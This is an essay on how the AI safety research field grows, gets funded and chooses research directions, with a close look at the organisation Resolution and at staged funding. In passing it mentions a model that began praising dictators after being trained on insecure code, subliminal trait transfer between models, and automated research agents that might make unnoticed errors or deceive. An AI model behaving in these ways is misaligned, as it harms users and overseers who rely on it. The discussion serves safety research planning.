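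Real fellows do change topics, and some move between programmes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports that 21.5% of 647 alumni from nine fellowships had done more than one. They may meet mentors with other ideas, although the technical programmes are closely linked. Thirteen fellows had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, an engineering course for people entering the field.

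In December 2026, Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal research fellowship for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. He labelled each with its research themes to see where the field was directing new researchers. These lists are a better guide to what newcomers will work on than a count of existing staff, but they record what mentors advertise, and fellows may end up doing something else. The count also leaves out the AI companies' own fellowships, and its results depend on how one draws the line between themes. Repeating it every year with the same labels could show whether the field is narrowing, which a single count cannot do.

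Rougher evidence suggests at least one strong tilt, towards empirical work. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work, mostly experiments on language models, and says that most fellowship teams do too. The figure is a personal estimate, and "empirical work" includes directions with little in common. But if the figure is roughly right, only a small minority of newcomers can learn theory from someone who does it.

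Funding makes researchers' choices more alike. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, chiefly Coefficient Giving, pays for most of the field's independent groups and training programmes. Researchers, grantmakers and company staff often live in the same few neighbourhoods and are friends, former colleagues or partners. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. He runs a competing organisation and offers no measurement of their influence. But in 2024 two academics in language processing, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, described a similar influence, saying that some of their colleagues took up mechanistic interpretability because students wanted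 advisers and funders wanted people to fund.

The concentration of funding matters even if the grantmakers are excellent. Suppose a good but unusual direction has a 30% chance of impressing any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, it has an 83% chance of convincing at least one. But a worthless direction with a 10% chance of impressing each funder would also have a 41% chance of getting support from at least one of the five. Several independent funders therefore give a field more variety, but also more waste. Five funders who read the same forum and ask the same advisers would behave much more like a single funder.

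A dominant funder can also end a lock-in that scattered funders could not. In the example of the 100 groups, no group would move to the better direction alone, but a funder who supported all of them could offer to fund the move if they made it together. Whether Coefficient Giving would use this power well depends on whether its staff notice that the field has gone wrong, and they learn about the field mainly from the people they fund.

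The field's social structure also differs from the networks Zollman compared. AI safety researchers are closely connected to each other but have few connections to the rest of science. According to Transformer, language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. This structure combines the drawbacks of dense and sparse networks, because errors can spread quickly inside the field while corrections from outside arrive slowly.

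### Wentworth's argument that the field rewards easy problems

We can't tell from these mechanisms which direction a field will settle on, but John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks he can predict it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compared the field to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. By his account, most safety researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

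His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months in a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers' instruments have been tampered with. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels encouraged, funders renew his grant, and he stays. Everyone can see that Bob has produced something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer.

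Differences in retention compound quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year 80% of those on the easy problem continue, compared with 40% of those on the hard one, regardless of how important either problem is. After three years the easy problem has 89% of those who remain. If they train the next generation, everyone copies their mentor and the same retention rates apply, the easy problem's share is over 98% after another three years.

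Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher he calls Carol starts thinking about the core of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier almost before she notices. She then finds a reason for the switch. He also suspects that AI companies adopt whichever theory of safety is most compatible with racing ahead, and illustrates this with an invented chief executive who must choose between two prominent thinkers on that basis.

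He blames recruitment above all. He says most newcomers in recent years came through university effective altruism clubs and were fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks progress on the core problems requires roughly the ability and knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate, and that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would recruit such people into a community mostly separate from the present field.

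Wentworth acknowledges that he is assuming the field is working on the wrong problems, and he refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His selection model does not show that the field is wrong, because, as he says, the easy problems might be the right ones. The model explains why popularity is poor evidence of importance, but it gives no reason to think that unpopular problems are more important.

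Working on problems that provide feedback may also be wise, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded after its disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Without regular tests, researchers can deceive themselves for years about a hard problem, just as they can about an easy one. But tests on current models can only reveal researchers' mistakes about those models.

One of the excuses Wentworth attributes to Carol is that work on near-term systems will help because those systems can then solve the harder problems. It may be an excuse when Carol uses it, but it is also a serious strategy, and a convenient belief can still be true. Bowkis and colleagues raise a better objection, that automated research could contain errors which neither people nor AI systems notice. Settling the disagreement will take argument and experiment rather than speculation about motives.

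Selection is also useful, because if Alice has no idea how to proceed, she probably should move to other work, and a funder who paid her to stay might get nothing for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had years of funding and firmly believed in working on the hardest problems, but still concluded that it would not succeed in time, so protection from the pressure to publish was evidently not enough. Wentworth could answer that the institute was tiny and that the field might have done better if it had sent the institute a hundred physicists.

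People can test that last claim sooner than the rest of his argument. Jacob Tsimerman's new institute plans to bring in dozens of mathematicians, who have roughly the technical background Wentworth asks for, although he singles out physicists. If several of them make progress within a few years on problems that existing researchers had abandoned, the field was short of skill. If most of them drift towards experiments on language models, the pressures he describes affect experts too. The institute's first grant already counts against the strictest version of his selection model, since the field's largest funder approved it before there were any results to reward.

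The network models give reason for caution about his proposal for a separate community. Rosenstock and colleagues found little benefit in withholding results from people, and Transformer's reports of reinvented methods suggest that isolation can lead researchers to duplicate existing work. But a group could publish everything and still judge its members by its own standards, which would protect unpopular work without depriving anyone of evidence.

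### What happens in larger and older sciences

Two studies of other sciences measured how fields change as they grow and as their leaders leave. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many. New papers did not displace the most-cited older ones sooner in the years with many papers, which suggests that adding researchers does not speed up the turnover of ideas.

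Chu and Evans found that in the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept receiving about as many citations each year, while citations to other papers declined. Citations also became more concentrated as fields grew. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1% received 1.5% of all citations, and at 100,000 papers a year they received 5.7%. Chu and Evans suggested that when there are too many papers for readers to consider each new idea properly, readers rely on well-known works, and a new paper has to fit in with those works to get noticed.

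The study shows an association, and larger fields tend to be older. A mature science may keep citing the same papers because they are correct. Citations also measure attention, and people often cite a famous paper out of habit while working on something different. But correctness is a weaker explanation in a field with no validated direction, because researchers there have less reason to think that the best-known papers are famous for being right.

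AI safety is probably still too small to have this problem on its own. Three thousand people writing two papers each a year would produce 6,000, fewer than electrical engineering published at the low end of that comparison. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, the total would pass 10,000 in under three years, and researchers with capable AI agents could reach that number much sooner. Safety papers also compete for attention within machine learning, which is already very large. A newcomer with an unfamiliar idea may therefore face the crowding that Chu and Evans describe before the safety field is large enough to cause it alone.

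*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) looks at much smaller units than the other study. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It defined narrow subfields of closely related work around each scientist's papers, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived. Because the deaths were early and mostly unrelated to the science, any difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the loss.

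After the scientists died, their collaborators published much less in those subfields, while everyone else published roughly 8% more. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from people who had not been active in the subfield, and these outsiders seem to have held back while the leader was alive. Deliberate obstruction explains little of this, since few of the scientists controlled journals or grant committees when they died. But outsiders were slower to enter where the leader's former collaborators held such positions or formed a close-knit group.

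An AI safety direction such as control or agent foundations resembles one of these subfields in that it is small, a few people are strongly identified with it, and their former students and colleagues advise funders and select fellows. The resemblance is imperfect because safety researchers can publish on a forum in an afternoon, and some leaders actively invite criticism of their work. The 8% increase is also modest. It suggests that prominent scientists discourage some newcomers, but it does not show that they close a field to new ideas.

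The study also measures entry to an existing subfield, and high citations do not prove that the newcomers' approach was closer to the truth. The detail about collaborators is the most useful one for a funder. When a leading safety researcher changes direction or joins another organisation, outsiders may hesitate to enter if the same close group still reviews proposals and chooses fellows.

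## Growing in stages and keeping the choice of direction open

Funders can expand some parts of a field now and others in stages, without waiting for proof that may never come. Some of what they pay for keeps its value even if a research direction fails, so the field can add it quickly. It can add the rest in stages, provided people can learn from the early stages whether the later ones are worthwhile.

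### Redirectable and fixed growth

Growth is easy to redirect if the people and equipment can soon move to another research direction and still be useful there. Computing time is easy to redirect because another team can use it the next week. A good software engineer may need a month or two to learn a new problem. A mathematician with ten years in one specialism may need much longer, and may prefer to leave the field. An institute built for a single approach is the hardest to redirect.

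Whether an institute can change course also depends on how much of its approach has failed. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields. They want to turn vague ideas about safety into exact definitions, then build mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. If one mechanism fails, they can try another, and they regard a proof of impossibility as a reason to restate the problem. But if nobody can define safety exactly enough for this work, most of what RESI has built will be of little use elsewhere.

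Short contracts shift the risk of staying flexible onto researchers. Someone with six months of salary left needs a result soon and will choose a project that is sure to produce one. Experienced people with other offers are the most likely to refuse such terms. A funder can avoid these problems by promising a researcher several years of support without committing to their current research direction.

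### What a pilot is worth

Take a direction with a 30% chance of working. Scaling it now costs 100 and returns 400 if it works, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 400 − 100 = 20. Alternatively, the funder can spend 20 on a one-year pilot that reveals whether the direction works, then spend another 80 on scaling only if it does. The expected gain is now

0.3 × (400 − 80) − 20 = 76.

The pilot does better because a failure, which happens seven times in ten, loses 20 instead of 100. If the year's delay destroys a fraction *d* of the return, the pilot's gain falls to 76 − 120*d*, which is still better than scaling at once as long as *d* is below about 47%.

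We can roughly estimate *d* by assuming that a direction's value is proportional to the time left to use it before dangerous systems arrive. With *T* years left, a year's delay removes 1/*T* of the return, and the pilot is better if *T* is more than about 2.1.

Few pilots would be this informative. If a pilot reveals nothing, the funder scales the direction anyway, spends 100 in total and gains 20 minus any loss from the delay. A more likely outcome in AI safety is that a direction passes its tests on current models but would fail on superhuman ones. If every sound direction passes the pilot and so do 80% of unsound ones, the funder scales 86% of the time and gains 0.3 × 400 − 0.86 × 80 − 20, or about 31.

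A pilot is also less valuable when staff can move to other research directions. If half of what the funder spends on a failed direction remains useful elsewhere, the funder gains 55 by scaling now and 83 by running a fully informative pilot.

| Case | Gain from scaling now | Gain from a pilot, before any loss from delay | Loss from delay that makes them equal | Years left above which the pilot is better |
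|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot reveals the answer | 20 | 76 | 47% | 2.1 |
| Pilot also passes 80% of unsound directions | 20 | 31 | 9% | 11 |
| Pilot reveals nothing | 20 | 20 | 0% | never |
| Pilot reveals the answer, half the spending reusable | 55 | 83 | 23% | 4.3 |
| Pilot passes 80% of unsound directions, half the spending reusable | 55 | 61 | 5% | 21 |

Irving told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence could well arrive in two to three years, but that it might take ten. If it takes two to three, even a pilot that perfectly separated sound directions from unsound ones would barely be worth the wait. If it takes ten, a perfect pilot would clearly be worth it, but one that passes most unsound directions still would not. How well a pilot tests a direction therefore matters about as much as the forecast, and a funder who cannot think of a good test should put more effort into making sure staff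 can switch directions.

A pilot is most useful when success is unlikely. If the chance of success were 10% instead of 30%, scaling now would lose 60 on average, while a fully informative pilot would gain 12. Funders who require pilots can therefore try stranger ideas than funders who commit everything at the start.

### Resolution's bets

The largest recent test of these ideas is Resolution, which launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of which solution a learning system reaches when many would fit its training data. The founders aimed for 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, or 7–13% of the technical workforce in McAleese's 2025 count. They had nearly 30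 within a couple of months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

The founders describe a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail". One theoretical aim is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough training and data. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not expect to prove it for neural networks.

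Another bet, which mixes theory and experiment, concerns personas, the clusters of traits that language models pick up from human writing. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, without comments marking it as insecure, and it also began to praise dictators. Irving explains that the two kinds of bad behaviour go together in the model's training data. Good behaviour can spread in the same way, so understanding these clusters might make it possible to preserve the good ones as models become more capable. But heavy training can damage them. Irving described a UK AISI experiment in which training a model to be consistent made its written reasoning less legible. Researchers avoided this in a later study by training more lightly.

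The portfolio also includes agent foundations, complexity theory and philosophy. The founders expect each research direction to fill gaps in the others. For example, game theory might show that debate is safe when both debaters play perfectly. That result would be useful only if training led them to play that way, and learning theory might show whether it does.

### Why the founders want scale now

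Their argument depends mostly on automation. AI agents became much better at running experiments from late 2025, and models have since begun to settle open mathematical questions, such as the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false. Theory should be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Running such agents on dozens of problems takes many engineers and a lot of computing power, and AI companies may share their best models only with organisations that have strong security. One large organisation can pay for this once and share it among its teams.

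They also want the researchers to work in one place. If superintelligence arrived in three years, separate groups that compared ideas every six months would do so only six times. They add that small theory groups have not yet changed how companies train their most advanced models.

The case for sharing is convincing because most of what Resolution wants to share can be redirected. Computing, security and software for checking proofs would be useful whichever research direction turned out best. The research divisions are less flexible. A handful of directors under Irving will choose their own directions and hire their own teams, and a director of learning theory will naturally hire learning theorists. This protects variety inside the organisation but makes it harder to move people between divisions.

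Shared automation could also make the bets fail together. If the agents produce plausible theory with a subtle mistake, every division may build on the same kind of mistake. The founders expect sharing to help instead, because a problem that one division notices will alert the others. They may be right, but this would not protect against mistakes that no division notices.

### What the $52 million depends on

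Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution's announcement, $108 million of this is the base and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. Neither condition requires a research result. Resolution could hire forty excellent people, use all its compute and still learn nothing about how to align a superhuman system. Its compute needs might rise because its agents were producing good work, but agents that keep failing also use a lot of compute.

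The option example gives an idea of what a research condition could add. Split the cost of 100 in the same proportions as the grant, so that the funder pays 67.5 at the start and 32.5 later. If the early work reveals whether the direction is sound, and the funder makes the second payment only when it is, the expected gain is

0.3 × 400 − 67.5 − 0.3 × 32.5 ≈ 43.

Work continues throughout, so nothing is lost to delay. This approach does better than even a perfect pilot if a year's delay would reduce the return by more than about 28%. If the second payment depends only on hiring, and the hiring succeeds, the expected gain falls back to 20. Resolution could recover some of the difference by moving money among its several bets.

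If a funder released $52 million only after a positive result, researchers would have a strong reason to find one, but Resolution wants to celebrate negative results equally. A better condition would release the money for a clear answer, whether positive or negative.

Irving has suggested what such an answer might look like, although he did not offer it as a milestone. He would like a simple mathematical model of current training methods, in which a system learns from human text and then repeatedly trains on data it has generated. The model should reproduce known effects, such as the way training on insecure code leads to wider bad behaviour. Another is subliminal learning, where one AI system passes a trait, such as a fondness for owls, to another through apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. He thinks some problems of this kind could be solved in six months or a year. If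 outside reviewers found after eighteen months that nobody had built such a model or shown why it was impossible, they should doubt the founders' belief that alignment theory still has plenty of easy discoveries left.

Resolution's founders may face a research test when they next raise money. They have said they want to be ready to raise at least ten times the $100–150 million they first sought, if they can show that they are pursuing many investigations in parallel. Meeting that condition would be better evidence that their automation works than that any of their bets is sound. By then, Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only initial funder, would also find it much harder to refuse, because dozens of jobs might depend on its decision.

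### Doubts about Resolution, and the replies

Much of the published doubt comes from the founders themselves. They are not confident that automated research will work in time, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone, and they refer readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving co-wrote. He gave 80,000 Hours one reason automation may favour capabilities. When DeepMind's programmers made a mistake in training the Go program AlphaGo, it lost to a human, so they noticed the mistake and fixed it. A mistake in aligning a superhuman system might leave nobody able to fix it. Irving imagined that every new generation of models had a 20% chance of a capability failure and a 20% chance of an alignment failure. Over five generations, a company would lose an average of one generation to capability failures, but the chance of at least one alignment catastrophe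 would be 67%.

Experiments on automated research have not yet resolved this worry. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements their agents made lasted through extensive further training on other tasks, and they warned that the results might not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

Resolution responds by checking work through both proof and experiment, and by having a model from another family review the first model's work. These checks should catch many errors, but they will help less with badly chosen definitions, and the founders suggest that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. To choose definitions well, they rely on experienced people, and they hope to collect enough examples of good judgement to train models in it.

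Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, suggested that alignment might be too poorly specified for theory to help. Irving replied that AI companies trust experiments because they have worked so well below human level, and that the companies might be right or wrong to expect this to continue, so the field should pursue both theory and experiments. This is a good argument for funding some theory, but it doesn't establish how much to fund or whether most of the money should go to one organisation.

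Reed also asked whether Resolution would put everything into one bet if time looked very short. Irving said no, partly because extra computing brings diminishing returns on any single bet, and partly because he expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent model. He also thinks staff need to know they won't lose their jobs without warning. These reasons make a disastrous concentration on one bet less likely, though diminishing returns would also justify keeping a weak bet going indefinitely.

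A more practical concern is that Resolution will hire the experienced people whom other new organisations need. Its founders admit this, and say they do not currently plan to train researchers who need substantial mentoring. A shortage of mentors already limits the field's growth, so the harm could be considerable. The founders propose to work with sister organisations that focus on training, and will spend part of the base grant on outside research and shared community infrastructure. They may also take on more training themselves. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, which describes a stream run by one of the founders, lists work on a fellows programme among its possible projects.

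Readers of the launch post mostly responded favourably. One commenter recommended adding research on alignment targets (what a very capable system should try to achieve) because the choice of target affects the rest of the work.

### Many small grants

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI's alignment team ran before some of its members left for Resolution, spread its money far more widely. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of over £15 million, which later grew to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and chose 60, so the average grant was about £450,000.

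Many of the recipients work in fields that had little contact with AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safer behaviour. Professors like these have posts to return to if a project fails, so the fund can stop supporting an idea without ending anyone's career. But they can also leave AI safety, and the field then loses what they learned.

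OpenAI, one of the fund's backers, has given a reason to want variety. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues for supporting work that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale. However, it had no influence over which projects the fund selected.

Small grants may not use up the money now available. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, Resolution's $160 million would pay for about 265 average-sized grants. That is more than two and a half times the number of shortlisted proposals, so a fund that large would have had to attract many more good applicants or accept proposals that its reviewers rejected early.

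The first awards date only from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research. UK AISI had promised another round that summer, but *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute still expects to make other academic grants. Small grants are valuable as pilots only if somebody can pay to expand the best ones. In the option example, a pilot that nobody follows up loses 20 even when it succeeds.

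### Programmes that try to produce new agendas

Adam Shimi set up Refine in 2022 because he thought the available mentoring favoured a few existing directions. The programme, hosted by the AI company Conjecture in London, paid aspiring researchers for three months to develop ideas of their own. *What I Learned Running Refine* describes its aim as creating researchers with "their own radically different agendas". Shimi ended it after one cohort. He concluded that pursuing that aim fully would take more effort, thought that MATS was already expanding conceptual research well, and considered his own research at Conjecture more neglected.

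One small cohort cannot show that such programmes don't work, but it does suggest that a new agenda takes more than three months and a stipend. When a reader asked whether anyone had counted the conceptual researchers earlier programmes had produced, Shimi knew of no figures. There also seems to be no count of the agendas produced by the PIBBSS and Iliad residency, which has a similar purpose. A useful count would include only agendas that differed from the work of the participants' mentors and still had people working on them after three years.

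MATS is a more encouraging example of growth in stages. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says it was then a side project by some students linked to a Stanford group. The foundation gave its early grantees a lot of freedom to explore. But it chose this example because MATS succeeded, and MATS took seven years to reach its present size, which is too long to repeat for someone who expects superintelligence in three years.

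Programmes could also evaluate people in stages, since employers find three months too short to recognise independent researchers. A mentor with two places can take eight fellows a year for three months each, or two for a full year. A mentor who keeps one fellow in four for an extra nine months can take between four and five a year. The extension would reveal most about research taste if fellows had to choose their own question and say in advance what result would make them drop it. There seems to be no published comparison of longer and shorter placements.

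### Stopping rules agreed in advance

A stopping rule is a written agreement, made before the work begins, about what evidence would end a research direction and who will judge it. Having one makes a bad result harder to explain away after an organisation has hired thirty people. Published examples from AI safety organisations are hard to find. Irving's promise not to dismiss people without warning covers how to stop a research direction but doesn't specify when to stop it.

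Stopping theoretical work after a fixed number of years without a success is a poor rule. For example, a sound direction might have a 30% chance of a visible advance in any year, and an unsound one a 10% chance of something that looks like an advance. A funder who stops after two years without an apparent advance would end 81% of the unsound directions, but also 49% of the sound ones. If a direction began with a 30% chance of being sound, two such years would reduce that only to 21%.

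Proven obstacles give much stronger grounds for stopping. Irving points to complexity theory, where three of the best-known results are obstacles to settling whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Each result rules out a class of methods, but other methods might still work. An alignment team could similarly agree to abandon a form of debate if someone proved that it could not overcome obfuscated arguments, and then look for a form to which the proof did not apply. For empirical work, a team can set a baseline to beat and a deadline for beating it.

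The rule should also cover what happens to the staff. People who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to present an unsound direction as promising, which could turn an informative pilot into one that passes 80% of unsound directions. In the option example, that reduces the pilot's value from 76 to 31. If guaranteeing job security were enough to keep staff reporting honestly, the funder could spend up to 64 on them each time a direction stopped, over three times the cost of the pilot, before the guarantee cost more than it gained. The guarantee would not help if the pilot misled because today's models are the wrong thing to test.

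### Several independent funders

A field with many donors can still depend on a single judgement about what to fund. More than a dozen governments, companies and charities support the Alignment Project, but they share one selection process. Having many donors protects the project if one of them withdraws, but it doesn't correct for a blind spot among the reviewers. Resolution's regranting will let working researchers make some funding decisions. They may see things that Coefficient Giving's staff miss, but they will probably share Resolution's views about which problems matter.

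New donors may not be financially independent of one another either. If their wealth comes from the same AI companies, they may all have to cut their grants at once. Staged growth is especially vulnerable to this because each later stage depends on money that has not yet arrived. A funder can reduce this risk by setting aside money for the second stage when it pays for the first, and releasing it only if the results give it reason to continue.
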